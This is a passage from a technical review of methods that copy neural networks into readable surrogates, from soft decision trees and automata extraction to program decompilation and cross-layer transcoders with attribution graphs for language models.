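A tree can leave out a less important feature that the model still uses. Of the trees extracted from ten models that predicted students' grades, seven included gender. Changing the gender input to those seven models moved the predicted grade by 0.31 to 0.70 points out of 20. In the other three models, whose trees didn't include gender, it still moved the grade by 0.11 to 0.32 points. An auditor can therefore use a small tree to discover that a model depends on gender, but not to rule that out.

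### Soft decision trees

All the trees so far make hard decisions, and most test one feature at a time. Such trees are bad at copying networks that respond smoothly to many features at once, as networks often do. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) fitted local surrogates to increasingly deep networks on five datasets. As the networks got deeper, linear surrogates lost fidelity fastest and ordinary trees also lost fidelity, while trees with soft decisions stayed closer to the network.

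Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, used this kind of tree to replace a network entirely. Each inner node i has a weight for every input value and computes a probability of taking the right-hand branch:

pᵢ(x) = σ(β(x·wᵢ + bᵢ))

Here x·wᵢ is the weighted sum of the inputs, bᵢ is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. A larger β makes the decision sharper. Each leaf holds a fixed probability for every class, and the probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the branch probabilities along its path.

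Because these probabilities change smoothly with the weights, gradient descent can train the whole tree at once instead of choosing tests one by one. Frosst and Hinton added a penalty for nodes that use their two branches unequally. Without it, some nodes sent almost every input down one branch and training got stuck.

On MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, a soft tree with eight levels of decisions reached an accuracy of at most 94.45 percent when trained on the true labels, while a neural network reached 99.21 percent. Training the tree on a mixture of the true labels and the network's output probabilities raised its accuracy to 96.76 percent, about halfway to the network's. These probabilities contain more information than a label, for instance that a particular 3 looks a little like an 8.

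Frosst and Hinton report accuracy rather than fidelity, but the accuracies of the network and the tree imply that the two agree on between 96.0 and 97.6 percent of the test images. Copying was less successful on a set of capital letters described by numerical attributes. Learning from neural networks raised the tree's accuracy only from 78.0 to 81.0 percent, while the networks reached 95.9 percent.

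Frosst and Hinton keep the explanation of a prediction short by using only the output of the most probable leaf. Averaging over all the leaves would be slightly more accurate, but the explanation would then involve every node in the tree. Even one path is long by Lipton's standard of simulatability. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so eight decisions take 6,272 multiplications, too many to do by hand.

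A person can instead display each node's weights as an image. In a smaller tree, one node separated 3s from 8s, and its weights showed the two areas where extra strokes would close a 3 into an 8. On positions from the board game Connect 4, the first node separated games with pieces at the edges of the board from those with pieces in the centre. This method depends on inputs that form a picture, and it would be much harder to use with 784 columns of bank records.

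The soft tree is also weak evidence about how the original network works. Frosst and Hinton write that the tree "works in a completely different way", and they recommend using it instead of the network to make predictions when an explanation is essential.

### Training a network that a small tree can follow

The methods above start from a network that has already been trained. *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2019) calls turning such a network into a simple model "somewhat ill-posed", because ordinary training does not favour functions that a small tree can match. But many networks can be about equally accurate on the same task, and some may be much easier to copy than others.

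Tree regularisation looks for one of these during training. Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, train the network's weights W to minimise

prediction error + λ × Ω(W)

where Ω(W) measures how large a tree one needs to copy the network. To compute it, they run the network on a set of inputs, fit a decision tree to its yes-or-no predictions, and take the average number of tests between the root and the leaf. They chose this average path length because it is the number of steps a person would take for a typical prediction. It does not limit the size of the whole tree, though.

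Gradient descent uses the rate at which Ω changes as each weight changes slightly. Fitting a tree doesn't provide this rate, because as the weights change, the tree stays the same for a while and then changes abruptly. Wu and colleagues therefore train a second, small network that takes the entire weight vector W and estimates the average path length. They train it on weight vectors from recent steps and on random ones, having computed the true path length for each. The estimate varies smoothly with W, so gradient descent can use it in place of Ω.

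They tested tree regularisation on recurrent networks, which process measurements in sequence, using data from 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis, data from 53,236 patients with HIV, and speech recordings. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. On the sepsis tasks, tree regularisation raised the AUC by 0.05 to 0.1 when the copying trees had average path lengths of 2 to 10. The usual penalties on large weights either left the network too complicated for a small tree to copy or made it inaccurate. Trees trained directly on the data were also noticeably less accurate.

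The final trees matched their networks on 81 to 93 percent of test examples, depending on the outcome. The lower figures matter because the network still makes the predictions. A sepsis specialist found the tree for mechanical ventilation sensible because it used measures of breathing. The tree for death in hospital predicted high mortality for some young patients without organ failure and low mortality for some young patients with it, which led to ideas about variables missing from the data. But death in hospital was also the outcome with 81 percent agreement, which Wu and colleagues measured on a network half the size. Some of the odd rules may therefore have come from the tree rather than the network.

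Using a single tree for all patients is also very restrictive, because a penalty strong enough to keep the tree readable makes the network too simple to be accurate. In *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks*, Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019) instead fit a separate tree in each of several expert-defined regions of the input, such as surgical and non-surgical patients.

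Penalising the sum of the path lengths did not work well, because training could reduce the sum by making the easy regions trivially simple and leaving the hard ones complex. Penalising only the most complex region fixed this, but training took about nine times as long because the most complex region kept changing. The final method penalises the few most complex regions together. On an artificial task with five regions, it reached 93.1 percent accuracy with an average path length of 8.2, while a single global tree penalty reached 84.5 percent with a path length of 6.3.

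Across six datasets, the regional trees agreed with their networks on 89 percent of examples on average. Wu and colleagues consider some disagreement desirable, because a network that always agreed with its trees would have no advantage over them. A stronger penalty can increase agreement, with some loss of accuracy. Their argument is reasonable for a hospital that wants good predictions, but an auditor who relied on the trees would be wrong about the network's output for about one patient in nine.

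The 2017 paper reported that, with a strong penalty, repeated training runs gave nearly identical trees, and that seven of ten runs on an artificial task gave exactly the same one. But the 2019 paper found that repeated runs often reached different solutions and that the path-length estimates were very sensitive to the training settings. It made the method more reliable by using more training examples for the estimator, fixing the random seed when fitting trees, and pruning branches that made no difference.

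### Exact conversion

Some models can be converted into a tree with no loss of fidelity. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) does this for random forests. If the trees in a forest test income only at £20,000 and £35,000, and debt only at £5,000, these thresholds divide all possible applicants into 3 × 2 = 6 cells. Every tree treats all the applicants in a cell alike, so the forest's vote is the same for all of them. A single tree that uses the same thresholds can therefore reproduce the forest's decision for every applicant.

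To find the shallowest such tree, Vidal and colleagues consider rectangular blocks of cells. If all the cells in a block have the same class, the block needs no tests. Otherwise,

depth(block) = 1 + the smallest value, over all thresholds, of max(depth(left part), depth(right part))

The algorithm stores the answer for each block for reuse. With 10 features and 5 thresholds each, there are 21¹⁰ blocks, more than 16 trillion, but the algorithm can rule out most of them without examining them. The problem is NP-hard, and so is just checking that a given tree matches a forest everywhere.

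They converted forests of ten trees, each with at most eight leaves, on six datasets. They also ran versions that minimised the number of leaves instead of the depth, and pruned the shallowest trees afterwards. The figures are average leaf counts.

| Dataset | Whole forest | Shallowest exact tree | Exact tree with fewest leaves | After pruning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breast cancer | 61.1 | 2,279.4 | 890.1 | 35.9 |
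| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 46.7 | 119.9 | 37.1 | 31.2 |
| Credit (FICO) | 47.3 | 71.3 | 39.2 | 15.8 |
| Pulsars (HTRU2) | 42.6 | 20.2 | 11.9 | 13.2 |
| Diabetes (Pima) | 53.7 | 460.1 | 169.7 | 79.0 |
| Seeds | 55.7 | 450.9 | 214.6 | 21.5 |

The smallest exact tree had fewer leaves than the forest on three datasets, but between 3 and 15 times as many on the other three. A tree with 890 leaves is too large for anyone to keep in mind.

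A single tree that copies a forest's vote has to represent the combinations of votes explicitly. Suppose a forest has eleven trees, each testing a different yes-or-no feature, and the majority wins. The forest has 22 leaves. An exact single tree with one feature per test needs 924 leaves, because it must follow every possible sequence of votes until one side has six. TREPAN could represent the same function with one test, "at least 6 of 11", so the size of the tree depends partly on which tests it may use.

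Much of an exact tree covers inputs that never occur, such as a pregnant man, because the tree must reproduce the forest's output for every possible input. Vidal and colleagues removed every test that had no training examples on one side. This cut the average number of leaves from 567 to 33, while average accuracy barely changed, from 80.4 to 80.3 percent. But the pruned tree is no longer guaranteed to match the forest on unusual inputs.

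*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) describes methods that remove trees from an ensemble and reweight the rest while guaranteeing that no output changes. These methods repeatedly search for an input on which the smaller ensemble differs from the original and add it as a constraint. Two methods from 2026 can remove more trees because they require agreement only on inputs that resemble the data. One of them also limits the requirement to inputs on which the original ensemble is confident. The result is still a set of voting trees rather than a single tree.

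Neural networks can also be converted exactly if their hidden units are ReLU units, which pass on their total input only when it is positive. Once we know which units are on, the rest of the calculation is a linear formula. A tree can therefore test the units one after another and put the corresponding formula in each leaf. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that such a tree exists for every feedforward ReLU network. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) converts a network with n units into a tree of depth n.

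These trees are rarely readable. *Towards Interpretable ANNs* (2020) notes that their size grows exponentially with the size of the network. Even a loan network with three inputs and one layer of 20 units can have up to 1,351 combinations of active and inactive units, each with its own formula. Each test in the tree checks whether a weighted sum of age, income and debt is positive. The network's hidden units compute these same sums, so the tree is faithful to the network but its tests are no easier to understand.

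A small decision tree can match a network exactly or almost exactly only if the network's function is simple enough. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) gives an algorithm that can find such a tree in polynomial time by examining the network's internal values as well as its outputs. The algorithm assumes that the network represents the tree's paths linearly in those internal values.

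## Copying a network into an automaton, a formula or a program

A decision tree only works on inputs that all have the same features, such as loan applications. But sentences, bit strings and patients' measurements over time can have any length, and the answer may depend on a count or an order rather than the value at one position.

Parity, or whether a string contains an even number of 1s, is a simple example. Changing any bit changes the answer, so a decision tree that tests one bit at a time must test every bit. It needs 1,024 leaves for strings of 10 bits and over a million for strings of 20 bits. The tree for 10 bits also doesn't work for strings of 11 bits.

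A person would read the string from left to right and remember only whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. A finite automaton works in the same way. It has a finite set of states, one of which is the start state, and a rule that gives the next state for each combination of current state and symbol. It accepts a string if it ends in one of the states marked as accepting. Parity needs two states:

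| State | Next state after 0 | Next state after 1 | Accepting? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| even (start) | even | odd | yes |
| odd | odd | even | no |

### From hidden values to states

A recurrent network also reads one symbol at a time. It keeps a list of numbers called its hidden state, h, and updates it with each symbol x by a learned function, hₜ = g(hₜ₋₁, xₜ). A classifier then turns the last hidden state into an answer. One hidden number is enough to compute parity:

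hₜ = ReLU(hₜ₋₁ − xₜ) + ReLU(xₜ − hₜ₋₁), starting from h₀ = 0

The right-hand side equals |hₜ₋₁ − xₜ|, so an input of 0 leaves h unchanged and an input of 1 switches it between 0 and 1. For the string 1011, h becomes 1, 1, 0 and 1, and the final 1 means that the string has an odd number of 1s.

Training would produce less tidy values, perhaps some close to 0.02 and others close to 0.97. But if all the values fall into two clusters, and the current cluster and the input bit together determine the next cluster, we can call the clusters "even" and "odd". The network then reduces to the two-state automaton.

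Finding the right clusters is harder when the hidden state has hundreds of numbers. In 1996, Omlin and Giles cut the range of each hidden number into equal intervals and treated each box this produced as a state of the automaton. With two intervals per number and 50 hidden numbers, this gives 2⁵⁰ boxes, about 10¹⁵. Other researchers ran the network on many strings and grouped the hidden states with k-means clustering, which sorts points into k groups. They had to choose k in advance, and if k is too small, a group can contain hidden states that behave differently.

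### Extracting an automaton with queries

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, divide up the hidden states only as far as they need to. They use L*, a 1987 algorithm that learns an automaton by asking a teacher two types of question. A membership query asks whether the automaton should accept a particular string. An equivalence query asks whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if not, requests a counterexample, a string that the proposed automaton classifies wrongly.

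The trained network acts as the teacher, much as it acts as the oracle in TREPAN. It can answer a membership query by classifying the string. Equivalence queries are difficult because there are infinitely many strings to check, so Weiss and colleagues approximate the answer with a second automaton, the abstraction, whose states are regions of the network's hidden space. They explore the two automata in parallel. When the two conflict, they run the network on the strings concerned:

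1. If the network contradicts the automaton from L*, the string is a counterexample, and L* uses it to build a better automaton.
2. If the network agrees with the automaton from L*, the abstraction is too coarse. The algorithm splits one of its regions in two and starts the comparison again.

For parity, L* starts with a single accepting state, because the network accepts the empty string. It then checks "0" and "1" with membership queries and finds that the network rejects "1", so it adds a second state before proposing its first automaton. The abstraction starts with one region, which contains the hidden states for both the empty string and "1", although L* puts these strings in different states. The network classifies both strings as L*'s automaton does, so the algorithm splits the region. The automata from L* and the abstraction now agree on every string, and the extraction ends.

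In practice, Weiss and colleagues make the first split much finer, cutting along the ten hidden dimensions that differ most, because otherwise the search can stop at a tiny, wrong automaton. Every counterexample is a string on which the network and the proposed automaton disagree, so the automaton never becomes more complicated than the network's behaviour requires. But it can still be too simple, because an automaton that agrees with the abstraction may not agree with the network. In one experiment, the algorithm accepted a two-state automaton for a network that had learned a five-state language.

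The method works well on networks that have learned a simple language. For each of seven standard test languages with up to five states, it recovered the correct automaton in under two seconds. Weiss and colleagues then trained 54 networks on random languages with five or ten states. For 36 of these networks, the extraction finished within 30 seconds and recovered exactly the training language. A different method, which cuts the hidden space into equal intervals, did not produce a complete automaton for the ten-state languages even in 1,000 seconds, and its partial automata often had more than 60,000 states.

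They also tried strings with balanced brackets. No finite automaton can recognise all such strings, because it would have to count arbitrarily many open brackets. L* produced a series of automata that each handled one more level of nesting than the last. After 400 seconds, the automata had reached eight levels and agreed with the networks on 99.98 percent of the training strings. When the counterexamples came from random strings instead of the abstraction, the automata reached only two or three levels. Searching the abstraction also turned up an unbalanced string that one network accepted, even though that network had perfect accuracy on more than 44,000 training strings.

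Extraction fails when the network has learned something complicated. One network classified simple email addresses with perfect accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings, but the algorithm soon found that the network also accepted "25.net". After three minutes, L* produced an automaton with 134 states that did little better than chance on the training strings. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could represent this network. They describe such cases as "annoyingly frequent". The counterexamples still reveal errors that ordinary testing missed.

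An extraction that stops early can miss these errors. For a network trained to recognise the digits 1 to 5 in order among other letters, L* proposed an automaton for the intended language after 9.5 seconds. Stopping there would have suggested that the network was correct, but after another 85 seconds of searching, the algorithm found that the network also accepted "aca11".

### Fitting a formula

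If a network tracks a continuous quantity, such as the speed of a falling object, a formula describes it better than an automaton, because the quantity can take too many values to list as states. Symbolic regression takes pairs of inputs and outputs and searches for a short formula that fits them. It builds candidates from variables, constants and operations such as addition and multiplication. Many programs use a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and combines the best candidates.

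Scientists have long used symbolic regression to look for laws in data. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, used it with deep networks, including on a cosmology dataset. With a trained network, one can collect the inputs and outputs of each small component and fit a formula to each component separately, which makes the search much easier.

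Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, did this for a network that had learned the parity of the last two bits. It outputs 1 if the current bit x and the previous bit p differ. For one component with these two inputs, symbolic regression found

v = 3.57(p − 0.41)(x − 0.41) − 0.61

The network's last layer multiplies v by −0.56 and adds 0.17x and 0.17p. Multiplying this out gives about 0.99(x + p) − 2.00xp + 0.01, which Zhang and colleagues simplify to

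y = x + p − 2xp

This equals 0 if the bits are the same and 1 if they differ, so it is correct. The formula is weaker evidence of how the network computes the answer, since |x − p| and (x − p)² give the same results for bits. The component does not multiply its inputs. It computes weighted sums and passes them through a simple nonlinear function, and its output only has to match the formula on the four possible pairs of bits. If both inputs were 0.5, the first formula would give 0.5 and the other two would give 0, and one would have to run the network to see whether any of them matched its output.

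### From a recurrent network to Python code

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, combine states and formulas in a method called MIPS, which converts recurrent networks into Python programs. It has four steps:

1. It searches for the smallest network that performs the task with perfect test accuracy.
2. It simplifies the weights without changing what the network does, using the fact that many different sets of weights compute the same function.
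3. It looks for bits or whole numbers in the hidden states. For example, the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 are all 0.2 plus a multiple of 1.5, so they can represent the integers 1, 2, 4 and 5.
4. It lists how these integers or bits change with each input, finds formulas for the changes, and puts the formulas into a program with a loop.

For parity, the resulting program implements the same two-state automaton, with one variable that starts at 0 and flips whenever the next bit is 1.

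Michaud and colleagues tried MIPS on 62 tasks and obtained a program with perfect accuracy for 32. They had left out tasks that their networks could not learn, so in the other 30 cases MIPS failed to extract a correct program from a network that had learned the task. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model when they ran the comparison, solved 30 of the 62 tasks when asked to write a program from examples, but MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not.

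MIPS succeeded at adding binary numbers but not at adding numbers in bases 3 to 7. On some of the tasks it failed, the hidden states were nearly discrete, but noise put a few wrong integers in the table, so no simple formula fit it. On others, such as finding the most frequent number in a list, the network used continuous values that MIPS could not turn into integers.

A correct program is not always easy to read. To compute whether two bits are both 1, MIPS produced a program with two state variables and a formula with six alternatives, where a person would write "c and d". Simplifying the weights often helps. It turned a program for adding the last five numbers, full of constants such as 480 and 190, into one that stores five numbers and adds them.

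The program for binary addition is both short and familiar. At each position it reads one bit from each number, s and t, and updates two variables:

sum bit = carry XOR s XOR t

new carry = 1 if carry + s + t > 1, otherwise 0

XOR gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. The ripple-carry method adds binary numbers the way people add on paper, carrying to the next column.

A tree can be run like a program, but only on inputs with the features it was built for. A program with a loop can handle strings of any length, so anyone can test it on longer strings than the network saw in training. Sometimes it can also be proved correct. Michaud and colleagues translated their addition program into Dafny, a programming language with automatic proof checking, and proved that it adds every pair of ten-bit numbers correctly, apart from any final carry. There are over a million such pairs, far more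 than the 65,536 examples in each test of the network. But the proof applies to the network only if the network and the program behave identically.

*Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026) reviewed 273 studies that combine deep learning with rules, logic or other symbols. Trees and sets of rules were the most common forms of explanation, but programs and logical formulas were becoming more common in language processing and planning.

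### Programs from transformers

A transformer's attention heads can draw on all earlier positions at once. Because the model does not pass a single hidden state from one symbol to the next, it has no obvious set of states to cluster. Researchers can still query it as a black box, and *Moving Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2025) describes 2024 work that extracted finite automata from transformers this way.

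But even a transformer trained on an automaton's output may not learn that automaton exactly. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports experiments with three small automata. Transformers learned the languages of two perfectly, but on the third they got at most 98.3 percent of symbols right.

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) extract programs from ordinary transformers. The programs are in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. "Select" determines how much each position draws on each earlier one, "aggregate" combines the values from those positions, and other operations change the values at each position separately.

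The method first translates the whole network into a program, with a separate variable for every path that information can take. The translation is exact if a fixed linear operation can replace the network's normalisation steps, which rescale the values in each layer. For a four-layer network that finds the most frequent character in a string, the program has 16,201,616 lines. The method then removes the lines that hardly affect the output, a form of ablation, and tries to replace the remaining tables of learned numbers with simple operations such as "find the same symbol". In this example, three lines remain, which calculate how often each character has occurred and choose the most frequent one.

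Huang and colleagues trained networks on inputs of up to about 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. Longer inputs are a useful check because a simplified transformer can match the original on familiar inputs but fail on new ones. They count an extraction as successful if the program matches all of the network's predictions on at least 90 percent of inputs.

| Type of task | Tasks | Network also works on longer inputs | Program extracted |
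| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithms, such as sorting and copying | 11 | 8 | 8 |
| Formal languages, such as balanced brackets | 17 | 14 | 9 |

Huang and colleagues found no short program for any network that failed on longer inputs. They see this as a finding about those networks rather than a fault in the method, since a network without a general procedure has no short program to extract. This is plausible for those six networks, but less convincing for the five languages where the network succeeded and the extraction failed. For instance, the method extracted programs for brackets nested up to 2, 4 and 12 levels, but not 3, because it could not replace the normalisation steps in the 3-level network.

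The program for four levels compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets so far. It allows another opening bracket if fewer than four are unclosed, and allows the string to end if none are. This is easier to read than an automaton with a separate state for each level. Other programs are less clear. The sorting program contains a learned function that no simple operation could replace, so Huang and colleagues worked out what it does from its outputs on twelve sample inputs. The 90 percent threshold is also too low for verification, because a program can pass it and still differ from the network on one input in ten.

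Zhang and colleagues instead change the transformer to make extraction easier. In their Discrete Transformer, each attention head copies one number from one position, and each arithmetic component usually has only two inputs. Training starts with soft mixtures of many possible inputs and gradually forces the network to choose one. The extracted programs had an accuracy of 1.00 on 20 of 24 tasks with whole numbers, compared with 21 for MIPS. They also closely matched the correct outputs on five tasks with continuous quantities, such as the height of a falling object. MIPS cannot handle continuous quantities. However, a calculation over the whole sequence may need more layers for longer sequences.

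The Discrete Transformer can also learn different algorithms for the same task. To find the larger of the last two numbers, the network normally computed p + ReLU(x − p), where x is the current number and p the previous one. When Zhang and colleagues removed the arithmetic components, it learned to find the larger number with attention and copy it, which gives the same answers.

These methods are still far from explaining a general language model. The largest networks that Huang and colleagues describe have four layers containing about three million parameters, and each learned a single task. Language models are far larger and learn grammar, facts and many different tasks from the same text. Huang and colleagues doubt that a simple RASP program could describe a whole language model, but one might describe part of it. Their program for copying a string without repeated symbols finds the earlier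 occurrence of the current symbol and outputs the symbol that came after it. Researchers have found attention heads that do the same, called induction heads, in language models. Huang and colleagues leave extracting such partial programs from language models to future work.

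## Replacing a language model's layers with sparse substitutes

A tree or program short enough for a person to read is unlikely to match a whole language model, which performs many tasks on an enormous range of inputs. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, has a vocabulary of more than 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), so there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts.

Researchers can instead build a large substitute that approximates each layer with one that has many more units, only a few of which are active on any given input. Nobody could read the whole substitute, but the calculation for one prompt uses only a small part of it, much as one prediction uses only one path through a decision tree. The substitute also has to reproduce the model's intermediate values, which constrains it more than copying only the final output would.

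A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, and each layer adds to these lists. The attention heads first bring in information from earlier tokens, and then a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network with one row of hidden units, processes each token's list separately. The substitutes described here replace only the MLPs, whose hidden units are often polysemantic, and leave the original attention heads in place.

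### Transcoders

A transcoder is a substitute for a single MLP. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders for models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The transcoder receives the same list of numbers x as the MLP and computes

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

Each number in z is the activation of one hidden unit. Researchers call these units features, though they are not inputs like age or income. A feature's row in W_enc, its encoder vector, determines which inputs activate it. The feature adds its column in W_dec, its decoder vector, to the output in proportion to its activation.

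The training target is the MLP's output. Training minimises

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ × (sum of the activations in z)

The first term is the squared distance between the two outputs. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is λ times the total activation, so a feature tends to stay at zero unless it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a less accurate copy.

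With transcoders in two layers, one can calculate how much an earlier feature contributes directly to a later one at the same token:

contribution = (activation of the earlier feature) × (its decoder vector · the later feature's encoder vector)

Suppose the product of the two vectors is 0.5. If the earlier feature has an activation of 4, it adds 2 to the later feature's total, and if it is inactive, it adds nothing. The activation depends on the text, but the 0.5 is the same for every text. The original MLP has no such fixed number, because the effect of one input direction on one output direction passes through many hidden units at once and changes with the input.

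The fixed part can be informative by itself. For one feature in GPT-2's first layer, Dunefsky and colleagues calculated how strongly each token in the vocabulary would activate it. The top tokens included "kowski", "owsky" and "zyk", so the feature probably responds to Polish surnames.

They also tried to work out what features in a later layer respond to without seeing the texts that activate them, since someone who had read the texts might notice only the connections that fit them. One feature received contributions from features for semicolons, years, surnames and an opening bracket. They guessed that it responds to semicolons inside citations, and the texts that activated it most strongly did include "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". In a separate test, they read the texts that activated 50 random features and saw a clear pattern for 41, a possible one for 8 and none for 1.

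The copies are not exact. One experiment replaced a single MLP with a transcoder and tested it on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", where the next two digits should be above 37. A few transcoder features recovered most of the model's performance, but even the full transcoder did not recover all of it.

### Cross-layer transcoders

When a separate transcoder replaces each MLP, the same concept often appears in layer after layer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a prompt that gives Zagreb's country and asks for Copenhagen's. For this prompt, the transcoders produced a chain of seven features that all represented Copenhagen. A reader would have to follow all seven steps to understand the explanation, and one missing feature would break the chain.

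Ameisen and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, therefore use a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature still receives its input at one layer, but it can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If a(k) is the list of feature activations at layer k, the reconstructed MLP output at layer m is

ŷ(m) = W(1→m) a(1) + W(2→m) a(2) + … + W(m→m) a(m)

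where W(k→m) holds the decoder vectors from layer k to layer m. Training minimises the squared difference between ŷ(m) and the true MLP output y(m), summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty

λ × Σ tanh(c × ‖wᵢ‖ × aᵢ)

Here aᵢ is the activation of feature i, and ‖wᵢ‖ is the length of the vector made by joining all its decoder vectors. The constant c sets how quickly the penalty rises. Because tanh levels off at 1, a very active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one. This makes the penalty closer to a count of active features than the penalty for ordinary transcoders is.

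Ameisen and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and one with 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The first had an average of 88 active features per token and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5 percent. For the second, the figures were 235 and about 21.7 percent.

Cross-layer transcoders need many parameters and a lot of computing time. Barez and colleagues point out that a model with L layers needs L(L+1)/2 sets of decoder vectors, which is 820 sets for 40 layers. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a 5-million-feature transcoder for a 9-billion-parameter model would take about 3,800 hours on a single high-end graphics processor.

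### How often the replacement model agrees

Ameisen and colleagues replace all the MLPs with the reconstructions and call the result the replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the target model's on 50 percent of the test prompts. They used only prompts that the target model completed correctly with less than 80 percent confidence. This excludes easy tokens and the target's own mistakes, so agreement on ordinary text may be quite different.

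One reason for the disagreements is that errors accumulate. During training, the transcoder receives the target model's intermediate values, but in the replacement model it receives values that its earlier errors have altered.

Measurements from 2026 vary widely, partly because they use different prompts and models. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter language model chose the same token as the original 98.7 percent of the time. Its prompts came from a narrow set of memory tasks, so this figure is not directly comparable with Anthropic's, which is about half as high.

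Replacement also works better in some parts of a model than in others. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that an image classifier performed close to normal when substitutes replaced only late layers, but got worse when they replaced every layer for every part of the image. In *DifFRACT* (2026), replacing all 32 MLPs studied in the image generator FLUX.1 preserved the pictures' overall composition and style and mainly changed textures, small objects and sharp edges. An image can still be roughly right after such changes, but in text a single different token can change the meaning of a sentence.

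### Restoring the exact output on one prompt

A replacement model that is wrong half the time on difficult prompts can't explain the outputs it fails to reproduce. To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model:

1. They run the target model on the prompt and record the attention patterns (how much each token draws on each earlier one) and the factors that rescale the values in each layer. They hold both fixed from then on.
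2. At each layer and token, they calculate the error e = y − ŷ, the part of the MLP's output that the features fail to reconstruct.
3. They add each error back as a constant.

By construction, the local replacement model then has exactly the same output as the target model, so the match is no evidence that the features are right. A transcoder that always produced zero would give the same match, because its error terms would contain the whole output of every MLP.

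The important quantity is how much of the calculation goes through features rather than error terms. Ameisen and colleagues draw the calculation as an attribution graph, whose nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the possible output tokens. Each connection shows how much one node directly adds to another. With attention and rescaling held fixed, the connections into a feature sum exactly to its total input.

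The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt rather than to error terms. The completeness score gives partial credit by measuring how much of the direct input to the important nodes comes from something other than error terms. One of Anthropic's example graphs has a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80. With separate transcoders for each layer, the scores for the same prompt are 0.37 and 0.78.

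*CLT-Forge* (2026), an open library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and a Llama model with one billion parameters. The transcoders' reconstructions do not account for 20 to 30 percent of the variance in the values they copy.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. Ameisen and colleagues remove the least influential nodes, typically keeping a tenth of all nodes and losing about 20 percent of the explained behaviour. They then group similar features by hand and label the groups.

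For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the answer. Features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 activate a "6 + 9" feature, which promotes answers ending in 5. Other features estimate the sum at around 92, and the two paths together produce 95.

### Testing a graph by intervention

A graph describes the local replacement model, so Ameisen and colleagues test it against the target model. They alter a feature's contribution to the target model's MLP outputs and check whether later features and the final answer change as the graph predicts. In the sum 36 + 59, when they suppressed the feature for the final 6, Haiku confidently answered 98, as if it had kept the approximate size and added 9 to 9. This supports the idea of separate paths. But when they suppressed the feature for the final 9, Haiku answered 91, although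 adding 6 to 6 should give a final digit of 2.

They also suppressed every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured the effect on the other features. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect, where 1 would mean identical rankings. So the graphs are a fairly good guide to which features affect each other.

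The tests of individual explanations are less strict than they may appear. Ameisen and colleagues often set features to the negative of their original value, because setting them to zero had too little effect. They usually change several features at once and report the range of layers where the effect is largest. The intervention also adds the same decoder vectors they used to calculate the direct connections, so those connections are almost certain to pass, and only the effects further along a path really test the graph.

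Those later effects are harder to predict. Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the target model and the local replacement model. One layer later, the results pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would be the same direction), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. A claim that one feature activates another in the next layer is therefore more reliable than an explanation with many steps.

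### What the graphs leave out

Because the attention patterns are fixed, a graph does not explain why the model attended to one token rather than another. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" caused this prediction, but not that the model attended to it because it followed the previous "Aunt". An induction head performs this step, the most important one, and the graph omits it. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" back to features at option B without explaining how the model identified 1945 as correct.

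Error terms can also hide the relevant calculation. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malware in a request with scrambled spelling, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

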